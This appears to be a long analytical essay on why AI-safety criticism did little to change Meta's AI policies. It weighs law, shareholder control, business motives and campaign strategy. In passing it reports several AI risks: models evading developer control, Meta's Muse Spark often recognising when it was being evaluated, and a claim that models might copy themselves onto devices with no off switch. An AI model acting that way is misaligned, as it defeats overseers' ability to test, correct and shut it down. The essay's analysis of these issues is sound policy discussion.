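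Meta's second framework resembles this law in ways that are unlikely to be a coincidence. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and Meta adopted the same figure. The law counts a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, and Meta added loss of control to its framework. Both include yearly reviews and protection for whistleblowers. The European code is a less likely source, because it also covers harmful manipulation, for which Meta still has no separate category. Meta published the framework three months after the California law took effect, so the deadline doesn't explain the date, but the release of Muse Spark on the same day probably does.

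The safety community helped bring about both the Seoul commitments and SB 53. ARC Evals, a small research group now called METR, did much to develop the idea that a company should name dangerous capabilities in advance and say what it will do if a model has them. It proposed "responsible scaling policies" in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. The British government asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November, and companies promised such policies in the Seoul commitments six months later. One of the organisations behind SB 1047 was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, drew on their report in writing SB 53.

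This is better evidence of influence than anything the protests or scorecards produced, but others also shaped the result. Governments had their own reasons to act once ChatGPT had made AI a public concern. Industry opposition, including Meta's, helped remove the parts of SB 1047 that worried developers most, such as the duty to be able to shut a model down, so Meta had to meet a weaker standard than the one its critics had proposed.

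SB 53 also makes it harder to credit the people who directly criticised Meta's first framework. Zvi Mowshowitz and the Center for AI Policy had attacked the rule that a model was critical only if it "uniquely" enabled a disaster. Meta's test is now mainly whether a model substantially contributes to one, but the law has a similar test, which is whether the model "materially" contributes. Critics had also objected that Meta excused its own models by pointing to other companies' AI. Meta's new definition of "net new" harm largely excludes that comparison, and so does the law, which exempts information only if people can get it from a source other than a large AI model.

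Some improvements don't obviously come from the law. For example, one strong hacking skill is now enough to trigger further tests, a rule that isn't in the law. It addresses the Center's complaint that Meta looked for all the dangerous capabilities at once. Meta has not explained what prompted the change. Its staff may have read the complaint in February 2025 and acted on it, or they may equally have noticed the problem when they used the first framework on a real model.

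## Why did the criticism have little effect on Meta?

Critics who wrote to Meta, protested outside its office or graded it had little visible effect, and what influence they had came mostly through governments. The most likely reason is that their main demand, an end to open releases, would have required Meta to give up a useful business strategy, and they had no way to make refusing worse for the company. Zuckerberg's control of Meta also made refusing easier. Other common explanations are partly true, but several do not fit what Meta did later.

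### Zuckerberg's votes

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares. *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (Frerichs, 2026), a letter from the Illinois state treasurer to fellow shareholders, puts Zuckerberg's holding at about 61% of the votes and 14% of the economic interest. Railpen, a British pension investor, gives almost the same figures in its *Pre-declaration* (2026).

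Other shareholders therefore cannot outvote Zuckerberg. Frerichs's office estimates that in 2024 most of them backed proposals for reports on child safety and on misinformation from generative AI, by majorities of 53% to 59%, but both proposals failed. The newsletter writer corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, made a similar calculation for the May 2026 meeting by subtracting Zuckerberg's votes from those against each proposal. A proposal on Meta's two-class share structure received 26.5% of the actual vote and 85.2% without him. These figures imply that Zuckerberg cast about 69% of the votes, more than his 61% of the voting power because many other shareholders don't vote, so a proposal that every other voter supported would have received only 31%.

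Investors put little pressure on Meta over catastrophic risk. None of the ten shareholder proposals that Boardroom Alpha lists for 2026 concerned it. The closest, on oversight of the data Meta uses for AI, won 10.2% of the vote. Excluding Zuckerberg's shares, it won 32.9%, so it would have failed even without his votes. Shareholder proposals are also normally advisory, so a company can ignore one that passes.

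Zuckerberg's votes also protect his job. At an ordinary company, angry shareholders can replace the directors, who can then replace the chief executive. At Meta, Zuckerberg decides who the directors are. John Elkann was re-elected to the board in May with 82.7% of the vote, although corpgov estimates that he received only 44.6% of the votes not controlled by Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg has promised to let the board approve the safety criteria for new models, but his power to remove directors who disagree with him weakens that promise.

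Zuckerberg's control of Meta made it possible for the company to ignore its critics, but doesn't explain why it wanted to. He could have used the same control to end open releases at once if the critics had persuaded him.

### What open weights did for the business

Giving models away hurt Meta's rivals more than it hurt Meta. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival charges $10 for a job that a customer could do for $4 by running Llama on rented computers. The rival has to cut its price or offer something clearly better. Meta loses nothing, because it earns its money from advertising. TIME reported in 2024 that the strategy had put competitors under financial pressure and won Meta many admirers in the software world.

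The Next Web's *It's literally the gulag* gives a longer version of this argument. Zuckerberg bet that models would become a commodity, so alike that sellers could compete only on price. Lasting profits would then go to companies with data and a large audience. Meta had both, so it would benefit from cheaper AI no matter who built the models. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $56.3 billion, a third more than a year earlier, and the number of advertisers using its AI tools had doubled to eight million.

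Later events support this explanation. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) describes how Meta hired new researchers and began to favour models that it could keep to itself and charge for. Meta had continued to release its best weights through three years of criticism, and it stopped once it had a reason to sell them.

The business motive explains Meta's thin risk policy less well. Meta could have published a safety framework in 2023 and still released Llama 2, which would probably have passed any reasonable test. The commercial risk of promising to withhold dangerous models was that Meta might one day have to do it. That risk was small and distant, and Meta accepted it in 2024 when governments asked.

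### Did critics have a promise to hold Meta to?

Meta was harder to embarrass than a company that advertises its caution. Anthropic attracts staff and customers partly by presenting itself as careful, so it could lose both if it broke a safety promise. Zach Stein-Perlman addressed his list of requests to Anthropic because he thought it was the most likely to listen. Meta presented itself to developers as open, so critics who called its releases reckless were attacking something it was proud of.

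In July 2023, Meta joined the voluntary commitments at the White House, though Kahn (2023) expressed doubts about them within days in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge*. Meta also had a web page about its commitment to responsible AI, as IBTimes UK noted later that year in *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. Neither the pledge nor the page ruled out releasing model weights, so critics could not accuse Meta of breaking its word when it released them.

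Meta's promise in Seoul was more useful to critics because it specified a document and a deadline, and Meta kept it. Critics had less success when they asked for things Meta had never promised.

### The staff and the Responsible AI team

Employees can pressure a company in ways that outsiders cannot, because the company needs their work. A common view is that few people joined Meta out of concern about existential risk, while many joined Anthropic for that reason. This is plausible, but there is no public data on why people joined Meta.

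Meta also broke up teams whose job was to think about harm. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that Meta cut one such group in September 2022, a year after a vice-president had publicly praised it. In November 2023, Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team. Most members went to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure, according to *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (Reuters, 2023). Meta said they would continue to work on preventing harm and be closer to product development.

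A safety specialist who works alongside the engineers may be able to change a model before it is finished. But specialists spread across a company report to managers with products to ship, and they no longer have a shared manager who can object on their behalf.

The reorganisation probably mattered little to the dispute over Llama. The Responsible AI team still existed when Meta released Llama 2 and when Holly Elmore's protesters gathered outside the San Francisco office. Any objection the team may have raised did not stop the release.

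By 2026 some people at Meta shared the critics' concerns. In July, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison). According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the signatories included Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research.

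The signatories asked the government, not their employers, to act, and Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown in September anyway. A few sympathetic employees, even senior ones, could do little without organising.

### Experts, supporters and suspicion

LeCun's disagreement with other experts probably helped Meta in 2023. A legislator who heard two Turing Award winners warn of extinction and a third, LeCun, call the idea preposterous could reasonably conclude that the experts did not agree. But Zuckerberg did not need LeCun to resist the critics, since he refused the joint slowdown ten months after LeCun announced his departure.

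Meta also had many supporters outside the company. TIME reported that venture capitalists and technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Jack Dorsey, praised Zuckerberg's 2024 defence of open release. Some of them were campaigning against laws that would have restricted it. Many academics used open models in their research, and the safety community was divided. Meta could therefore point to independent people who agreed with it. It also had more reason to please programmers than campaigners, because programmers decide which company's models to build on. But their support didn't bind Meta either, and it kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 although these supporters had valued open weights.

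Critics also faced the suspicion that they were helping closed rivals. Zuckerberg encouraged this suspicion in 2024, and in July 2026 he again criticised rivals who wanted tighter controls, according to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models* (2026). The suspicion has some basis, because limits on open weights would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic whatever the critics intended. There are personal ties too. Platformer's columnist, who called Zuckerberg's August essay "facile" and "self-serving", disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

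The charge of lobbying for closed labs is much weaker when made against the campaigners. Elmore and Anthony Aguirre want a pause that would stop those labs too, and the AI Safety Index also criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for weakening their safety promises. But a reader who didn't know this could easily dismiss the criticism as lobbying, and Meta did not have to answer an argument that people had already dismissed.

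Meta was also used to hostile coverage. Its business had survived the Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018, in which a political consultancy turned out to have harvested data on millions of Facebook users. By August 2026, four US states were seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties from Meta over harm to children, according to Platformer. A non-profit's failing grade was a minor problem by comparison. *Call us whatever the hell you want* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article about Meta's advertising campaign for AI, makes the company's attitude clear in its title. Still, Meta has reacted to some stories within days, so it cannot be indifferent to all bad publicity.

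### Did Meta simply find the arguments weak?

Meta's defenders say instead that the company considered the arguments and found them unconvincing. On this view, the criticism had little effect because the arguments were weak. The early Llama models have not caused the catastrophes that critics feared, so Meta's judgement of those models has held up so far.

Zuckerberg set out his reasons most fully in his August 2026 essay. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want conflicting things. He therefore rejects what he calls the conventional view, that engineers with enough time could produce one. To support his case for a balance of power, he writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. In an interview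 for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others discuss.

He is more cautious about biological and chemical weapons. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He also says the subject calls for humility because there are few historical precedents.

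The lawyer example assumes that each lawyer works for their client. Safety researchers doubt that people will be able to make a superintelligent system do what they want. If the researchers are right, giving everyone a copy would not balance power between people, because people would not control the copies. The example also depends on a court, with a judge and a chance to appeal. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would deal with an irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic.

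Even a good argument from August 2026 would not show that Meta had weighed the matter carefully in 2023. Meta's defenders have better evidence in Zuckerberg's 2024 article, which discussed misuse and China in some detail. They can also cite Meta's published rating of Muse Spark as high risk for biology before safeguards were added. Meta would probably not have looked so hard if it had thought the whole subject was nonsense, although California law by then required it to publish an assessment.

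Zuckerberg's convictions are hard to separate from his interests. Platformer observes that the proposals in his essay would all help Meta. He wants faster construction of data centres, fewer restrictions on training data, and continued limits on exports of advanced chips, which hold back Meta's Chinese rivals. He also wants legal protection for distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He may sincerely believe in all of these proposals. From 2023 to 2025, both his beliefs and Meta's business interests favoured open release. In April 2026 they conflicted, and Meta kept its new model closed. It had a safety reason as well as a commercial one, but Zuckerberg's belief in spreading power widely was plainly not enough to make Meta release the model openly.

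### The chatbot rules on children

Other people have made Meta change course quickly. In August 2025 Reuters examined an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages for Meta's chatbots. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

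Reuters sent Meta questions early that month, and Meta deleted the passages before the report came out. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company should never have allowed such conversations. He called the passages inconsistent with Meta's policies and admitted that the company had enforced those policies unevenly.

On 15 August 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to announce an investigation (Hawley 2025). He demanded every version of the rulebook, records of incidents, and the names of those who had changed the rules, all by 19 September. Hawley had also signed the 2023 letter with questions about LLaMA, but he did not open an investigation then. His new letter cannot have caused the deletion, because Meta made the deletion before he sent it.

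Meta conceded little else. Stone said it had not revised other passages that Reuters had questioned, and the company refused to provide the updated rules. Earlier press coverage had even less effect. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, yet the rule was still in place when Reuters asked about it. Reuters had written evidence that Meta permitted the flirting, which the earlier reports apparently lacked.

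### The petition against keystroke tracking

In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would record their keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements, and take occasional screenshots, to teach AI models how people use computers. It called the programme the Model Capability Initiative. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that staff could not opt out at first. They feared the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some thought they were training their replacements.

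On 12 May employees found leaflets in meeting rooms and beside vending machines at several offices. The leaflets called the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked people to sign a petition, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). More than 1,600 people signed it that month, and the total later passed 1,800. Staff in Britain were also trying to form a union.

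Zuckerberg defended the tracking at a company meeting, saying that models learn by "watching really smart people do things". Three weeks after the leaflets appeared, Meta relaxed the rules. Anyone could stop the recording for 30 minutes at a time, and a few groups could opt out completely, including people who regularly handled sensitive information (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*). The vice-president who announced the changes told staff that "we have heard your concerns". Critics of Llama never got such a clear acknowledgement that they had changed something.

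The organisers said this was inadequate and demanded that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever". Meta suspended it on 22 June, but the immediate cause was concern about data security, not the petition. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that private conversations and performance data had been open to everyone in the company. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* notes that the petitioners had warned of such a breach. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, admitted that the programme had not met the standards in its own privacy review.

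In September the programme was still on hold, and Meta said that taking part would be voluntary if it resumed. That would resolve the staff's original complaint, though the leak may have influenced Meta as much as the petition did.

### What these cases had in common

| | Chatbot rules | Keystroke tracking | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pressed | Reuters, then a senator | Meta's employees | Safety researchers and campaigners |
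| Demand | Explain the rules, then hand over the records | Scrap the programme | Stop releasing model weights |
| Speed | Days | Three weeks from the leaflets to the first concession | More than two years before Meta closed its leading model |
| What Meta conceded | Deleted the passages on children | Pauses and limited opt-outs, then suspension after a leak | Nothing clearly traceable to the campaign |
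| What Meta held back | Other disputed passages and the new rulebook | Permanent cancellation | An end to open releases |

In both successful cases, Meta could satisfy critics with a small concession. Deleting a few passages from a rulebook did not affect its business, and a 30-minute pause left it with most of the data. It resisted larger demands. Critics of Llama made a large demand from the start, and it had no obvious smaller version, because a company either publishes a model's weights or does not.

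Reuters and the employees were also complaining about things Meta was already doing. Reuters could quote the rulebook, and the employees had the software on their own laptops, so nobody had to accept a forecast. The catastrophic-risk campaign was asking Meta to prevent a disaster involving models that did not yet exist, and serious researchers disputed whether it would ever happen.

Open weights had thousands of supporters, and Meta had never promised to stop releasing them. By contrast, hardly anyone would defend chatbots that flirt with children, and Meta's spokesman could not, because the company's published policies forbade such behavior.

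Meta also stood to lose something if it refused its employees, because they were the source of the data it wanted and their morale was already terrible. Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs in May, and Bosworth compared the mood to the Cambridge Analytica period, according to The Next Web. Over child safety, Meta faced a legal threat, and the shareholder group ICCR (2026) warned that any damages would come out of Meta's own funds. The AI safety campaigners could not withhold their labour from Meta, and nobody could sue it for a catastrophe that had not occurred.

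### What two cases cannot prove

Similar pressure sometimes fails, and these two successes cannot show how often. According to ICCR, the European Commission made a preliminary finding in April 2026 that Meta was failing to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. The Commission said that children could enter a false date of birth, and that Meta had disregarded evidence of the harm to them. Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. This complaint had documented harm, a sympathetic cause and a powerful regulator behind it, yet by the Commission's account Meta had still not fixed the problem. That may be because checking the ages of billions of users would cost far more than editing a rulebook.

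The two cases also differ from the dispute over Llama in several ways. Meta might have given way because the demands were easy to meet, the evidence was strong, its opponents had leverage, or some combination of these, and two cases are too few to tell which. The employees' success is especially hard to interpret because nobody knows whether Meta would have suspended the tracking if the data had not leaked.

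## Would the effort have been better spent elsewhere?

Some of the effort would probably have been better spent elsewhere, though critics spent less time on Meta than the volume of argument suggests. By a rough estimate, they spent about one person's working year on it, mostly on scorecards that covered several companies at once. If the only aim is to change the company being criticised, that time is probably better spent on a company that responds to criticism. Meta is a more reasonable target if the criticism also reaches lawmakers and engineers. Meta has mattered more since October 2026, because by then it had caught up with its rivals and still refused to slow down with them.

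### How much effort went into Meta?

Nobody recorded how many hours critics spent on Meta, so any estimate is a guess, but their actions are easier to count. Elmore (2023) announced her demonstration ten days ahead in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*. Zvi Mowshowitz, the Center for AI Policy and Zach Stein-Perlman (in *Meta Frontier AI Framework*) reviewed Meta's first safety framework in detail. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined five companies' frameworks, including Meta's. SaferAI's study, the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch also covered Meta along with its rivals.

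| Activity | Companies covered | Guess at total hours | Meta's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest of September 2023 | 1 | 270 | 270 |
| Three reviews of the first framework | Mainly Meta | 60 | 60 |
| MIRI's review | 5 | 400 | 80 |
| SaferAI's study | 12 | 780 | 65 |
| AI Safety Index, four editions | 6 to 9 | 8,000 | 1,090 |
| AI Lab Watch | 7 | 1,500 | 215 |
| Forum threads and arguments with LeCun | Mainly Meta | 250 | 250 |
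| **Total** | | | **2,030** |

The figure for the protest assumes that 30 people came for four hours each and that preparation took 150 hours. Thirty is plausible, since a forum writer complained in 2025 that AI protests in San Francisco still drew fewer than 50 people. There may also have been more than one protest at Meta, since *Holly Elmore*, a page of extracts from Scott Alexander's blog, mentions her "protests" there. The table leaves out campaigns for laws, which would have applied to every large developer.

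Even if every guess is three times too low, the total is only about three years of full-time work for one person, at about 2,000 hours a year. More than two-thirds of the hours went to the four projects that compared companies. Leaving Meta out of those would have saved less than Meta's share of the hours, because the Future of Life Institute would still have had to choose indicators and recruit reviewers. Critics could realistically have moved only about 600 hours to other work.

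The comparative projects gave OpenAI and Anthropic about as much attention as Meta, and those two probably got more elsewhere. Elmore organised a protest at OpenAI in February 2024. Stein-Perlman addressed his list of requests to Anthropic, and another forum writer compiled a long dossier on that company's lobbying and allegedly broken promises, with questions for its staff to ask their managers. *Anthropic*, another page in the archive of Alexander's blog, lists 46 issues that mention the company between December 2021 and April 2026. OpenAI appears in 31 of them and Google in 16, while Meta is not among the twelve subjects listed as most often appearing with Anthropic. Many of the mentions are friendly, so they measure interest more than criticism.

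*What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective on the safety community, argues that its members hardly criticised any leading AI company until recently. The most notable early exceptions it gives are Alexander's objection to OpenAI and another writer's partial defence of the company. If this is right, criticism of Meta did not crowd out scrutiny of its rivals, because the community had done little to scrutinise any of the companies.

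### A simple comparison

One way to compare targets is to multiply three numbers: the chance that criticism changes the company, the company's share of total AI risk, and the fraction of that share the change would remove. Any effect on other audiences, such as legislators, is then added. The numbers below are invented, and both campaigns are assumed to cost the same.

| | Responsive company | Meta |
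|---|---|---|
| Chance that criticism changes the company | 10% | 1% |
| Share of total risk | 15% | 25% |
| Fraction of that share removed | 5% | 20% |
| Expected reduction in total risk | 0.00075 | 0.0005 |

The responsive company is ten times as likely to change, but it already takes more precautions, so each further change removes less risk. On these numbers, it is a 50% better target. Meta becomes the better target if its chance of changing exceeds 1.5%, the point at which its figure (0.015 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.00075) equals the responsive company's. Few people could know whether that chance is 1% or 2%.

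Effects on other audiences can also reverse the result. Suppose a law would remove a tenth of all risk. Criticism of Meta makes up the difference of 0.00025 if it raises the chance of that law by at least 0.25 percentage points more than criticism of the other company would. The low threshold helps the case for criticising Meta, but it also weakens the calculation, because an effect that small would be impossible to detect and supporters of almost any campaign could claim one.

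Meta's share of the risk is as uncertain as its chance of changing. If its share were 5% instead of 25%, its chance of changing would have to exceed 7.5% to make it the better target. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* judged that Meta had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model and found no obvious reason to expect one, but Muse Wonder has since made that judgement out of date. Meta has lost ground in open weights, however, because China now produces the best models, as Astral Codex Ten notes. DesignRush, a trade newsletter, reported in August 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 46% of the text American businesses processed with AI. A critic of Meta's open releases could therefore affect a smaller part of the danger in 2026 than in 2023, though the models had become far more capable.

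### Why shame the companies that listen?

In August 2022 Alexander asked whether safety researchers should be as hostile to AI companies as environmentalists are to oil companies. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) opens with his picture of a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties. He wrote that many safety researchers thought unaligned AI could end the world and that delay was the best hope, yet they were on good terms with the people building it.

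He objected to hostility because he thought a campaign of shame would do most harm to the companies that would respond to it, and he named DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, by Katja Grace, restates the worry that criticism would discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, and that reckless ones would develop advanced AI first. Grace disputed this, and thought that slowing AI down deserved much more serious consideration than it was getting.

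Meta was not on Alexander's list. His argument is a reason not to shame careful companies, because doing so could hand their lead to someone worse, and a public attack on Meta would do the least damage of this kind. To include this in the comparison, suppose attacking the responsive company has a 5% chance of raising total risk by half a percent. The expected increase in risk is then 0.00025, which makes the two targets exactly equal.

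Private persuasion avoids that drawback, which is the best argument for approaching companies such as Anthropic quietly. But closeness to a company has its own problems. In an April 2026 discussion, *Have we already lost?*, one commenter observed that working with leading developers may reliably increase a person's influence without making that influence predictably good. Another responded to the claim that the safety community has no real existence independent of Anthropic, calling it an exaggeration because many safety organisations are separate from the company.

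A responsive company may also go back on its promises. The 2026 safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their promises to pause, just as Meta had. A forum essay written before Meta had a safety framework predicted something similar, arguing that the cost of computing forces every leading developer to maximise profit, so internal policies last only while they are convenient. Its example was Meta, which had published no such policy and had apparently suffered no political or commercial harm as a result. The essay recommended that campaigners spend their time on legislation instead.

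### Laws, insiders and research

Legislation has the best record of the alternatives, since promises to governments and a California law explain most of what Meta put in its safety frameworks. A law also applies to a company whose chief executive disagrees with it. Using the invented numbers, 2,000 hours of work on a law that removes a tenth of all risk would reduce risk as much as criticism of the responsive company if the work made the law 0.75 percentage points more likely to pass. One extra worker on a well-run state campaign might manage that, though a bill that already has dozens of lobbyists is less promising.

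Not everyone accepts that laws would help. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that burdening AI companies with regulation "cannot possibly work", and that slower development would probably not be more careful. Stein-Perlman was pessimistic about what legislators would pass. In September 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, as listed on Reletter, that strong regulation was "not on the table" and that every leading American developer opposed it to some degree. He thought weaker rules were making progress, and California's SB 53 became law that month.

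Some reviews of Meta's risk policy could also help campaigns for laws. *An Open Letter to EA and AI Safety on Decelerating AI* notes that Meta and OpenAI both wrote letters against SB 1047, the stricter California bill. A legislator who gets such a letter has reason to ask how the company handles risk when no law applies, and a critic who has studied its policy can answer.

Campaigners also have limited political capital. In a discussion on Elmore's page, one participant quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who ranked an early pause far down his list of requests to policymakers. He thought it would use a lot of political capital for the benefit, and preferred intense work on alignment and on governments' ability to supervise companies. Elmore said Shulman had since told her that he objected to one party pausing alone. The longer quotation suggests that he also thought a pause would be more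 useful later.

People inside Meta might influence it with less effort. According to DesignRush, Meta's chief scientist signed a letter supporting a slowdown on the day Zuckerberg published an article arguing for superintelligence for everyone. A chief scientist can see test results that outsiders never see and can object before a release. But even a senior ally was not enough to persuade Zuckerberg, who still refused to slow down.

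Working for an AI company can also change a person's mind. Elmore (2022), in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread she began that year and still used in 2025, accused effective altruists of a "serious courage problem" in dealing with AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed and said he had struggled with this himself, especially while he worked at OpenAI. He thought money and peer pressure affect even people who believe they are immune. That is a drawback of sending safety researchers to Meta, although someone who never joins cannot object from inside.

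A middle course is to help a company write its policy without joining it. When Meta published its first framework, one forum reader called it a stronger commitment than they had expected, and thanked the people who had pushed companies to make such promises "and helped them do so". Such help gets less publicity than a protest, and the company has to want it, as Meta did once it had a deadline to meet.

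Technical research is the alternative that depends least on Zuckerberg's opinion. If someone found a way to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, Meta could keep releasing weights with less danger. The forum essay on profit made an exception for technical safety work because companies want products that behave predictably and will often adopt work that helps. Researchers still have to find the method, and a company has to use it even when it makes a model slower or less capable.

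Most of the 600 movable hours would have been no use to a laboratory. One person who planned to attend the Meta protest reasoned that they were less likely than their peers to want a job at an AI company or in government, and so had less to lose by going. They added that some of their funding probably came indirectly from Meta, as much of the community's did, because one of the community's largest donors co-founded Facebook, and they wanted to correct for any bias this created. Their afternoon at the protest did not take time away from research.

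### The people who overhear

The main argument for criticising Meta is that the criticism reaches people other than Zuckerberg. Elmore made a general version of this argument in a debate about pausing AI that Alexander summarised. Elmore said effective altruists were used to working with companies and regulators, and had less confidence in protests and advertisements. But the public in most Western countries disliked AI and wanted to stop it, Elmore argued, so campaigners who agreed had democratic support.

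Her protest reached people who had not been there. The following week, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum covered it under a headline that used her phrase, and beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* reproduces part of that article. The article also gave the opposing view, that only an open approach can make AI trustworthy. Engineers who had heard only Meta's account of openness now had a reason to look at the protesters' account.

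Engineers matter because AI companies compete for them. In a discussion of very large language models, one forum member argued that if a tenth of researchers refused to build such models, companies would be slower even if they found replacements. They did not know how many refusals it would take to delay advanced AI by, say, five years. Meta was offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, so it clearly found good ones scarce. But this does not show that safety criticism made them scarcer, and anyone Meta could attract at that price had probably already heard the criticism.

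### Would silence reward carelessness?

If critics address only companies that listen, a company faces more demands once it starts listening and can avoid them by ignoring its critics. Stein-Perlman, for example, made requests of Anthropic, though he would have had more to ask of any other company. He corrected for this in his scorecard by applying the same questions to every company.

Exclusion is another way to penalize carelessness. When leading developers set up an industry safety body without Meta in 2023, a forum reader took Meta's absence as a good sign. If Meta had joined without changing its approach, the reader would have suspected that the body was just for show. Another reader hoped Meta would improve its safety work and then join. On this view, criticism that seems to have no effect on Meta still protects the reputation that more careful companies have earned.

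The weakness of this argument is that Meta's critics did speak out, and Meta still lost little by going without a safety framework until 2025. Max Tegmark, whose institute publishes the AI Safety Index, told Axios that the index's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that over half the companies took part in 2026, after almost no interest at first. He has an obvious reason to think so, and he named no decision that the survey had changed. Still, the French company Mistral, which had not answered the survey, defended its open models to Axios when it received a failing grade, so it at least thought the result worth a reply.

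### One refusal can defeat a slowdown

Meta matters more to a coordinated slowdown than its share of the risk suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and others were calling for one in the autumn of 2026, and Zuckerberg refused. Forlini quotes a post on X explaining why his refusal could make the slowdown fail: "One defection breaks the entire strategy", because the other companies must speed up again or be overtaken. She also cites an Anthropic article, published the day before hers, which suggested that AI models might begin to copy themselves "within months". Anthropic thought this most likely on household devices such as smart ovens and televisions, which have no central off switch.

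Campaigners who want developers to agree to a slowdown gain most by persuading the one least inclined to join, if they can persuade it at all. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a slowdown needs five developers. Four would each agree with a probability of 80%, and Meta with a probability of 5%. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁴ × 0.05, or about 2%. Raising Meta's probability to 10% doubles that to about 4%. Raising another company's probability from 80% to 90%, a change twice as large, brings it only to 2.3%.

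In practice the decisions are not independent, because a company is more willing to slow down when it expects its rivals to do so. This makes Meta's answer even more important, and it is also why critics could not safely ignore Meta while it was behind. Bill Nguyen, an entrepreneur whom Forlini interviewed, said Meta had caught up "way faster than I thought". By October 2026, Meta was able to spoil an agreement that could have worked without it at the start of the year.

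Meta's agreement alone would not have been enough. Forlini reports the view that a slowdown requires the agreement of every company in both the United States and China, and Chinese developers had not agreed either. If a sixth party is as unlikely to agree as Meta, the 2% in the example falls to 0.1%, and doubling the probability that Meta agrees raises it only to 0.2%.

Public criticism is also a doubtful way to get Zuckerberg's agreement. Two forum members discussed whether Anthropic could have arranged a slowdown with OpenAI and Google if it had really tried. One put the chance at about 10% and suggested hiring professional negotiators to work on it full time. The other guessed 1% or 2%, and thought Meta, DeepSeek and xAI would be so much harder to bring in that this member was unsure whether the leading companies should slow down alone. Some organisers from PauseAI, a campaign group, told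 another forum member that they wanted governments to impose a slowdown on everyone. A law would remove the need to persuade Zuckerberg, so the danger of a single refusal is a better argument for legislation than for another protest outside his office.

### Which criticism was cheap and lasted?

Detailed reviews of Meta's policies were probably the best use of effort. Each took perhaps a few days, and readers could still use it 14 months later to check the second framework point by point. The Center for AI Policy's complaint about misuse, for example, gave outsiders a standard for judging Meta's addition of loss of control, though it may not have caused that addition.

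MIRI's review has also held up well. In it, MIRI pointed out that mature industries assess risk more strictly than AI companies do, even though those industries' worst accidents fall far short of human extinction and what they test cannot interfere with the test. Meta later acknowledged a version of the interference problem when it reported that Muse Spark often recognised when it was being evaluated.

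Companies can easily ignore reviews. A week after Stein-Perlman called xAI's framework "dreadful", the company had not replied to him. Reviews also depend on very few people. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* introduced a companion site on how companies test for dangerous capabilities, which Stein-Perlman said was about the only analysis of its kind, as far as he knew. He stopped maintaining his scorecard in September 2025, and his newsletter's last listed issue is from the same month. An hour spent on work that nobody else is doing is likely to be worth more than an hour spent adding to the many replies to LeCun.

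The arguments with LeCun took up the time of some of the world's leading computer scientists and barely changed his position. They can still be read mainly because a reader spent a few minutes copying one thread, including Russell's example of the coffee robot, from Facebook to a forum. Nobody did this for most exchanges on social media.

Organising a protest takes far more work than attending one, as Elmore's account of the February 2024 protest at OpenAI shows. She had planned a general demonstration, then added a demand about OpenAI's work with the Pentagon after the company changed its usage policy. In the press release she mistakenly called that policy OpenAI's charter, which made the change sound much more serious. She spent hours tracking down copies of the error while handling the media almost alone.

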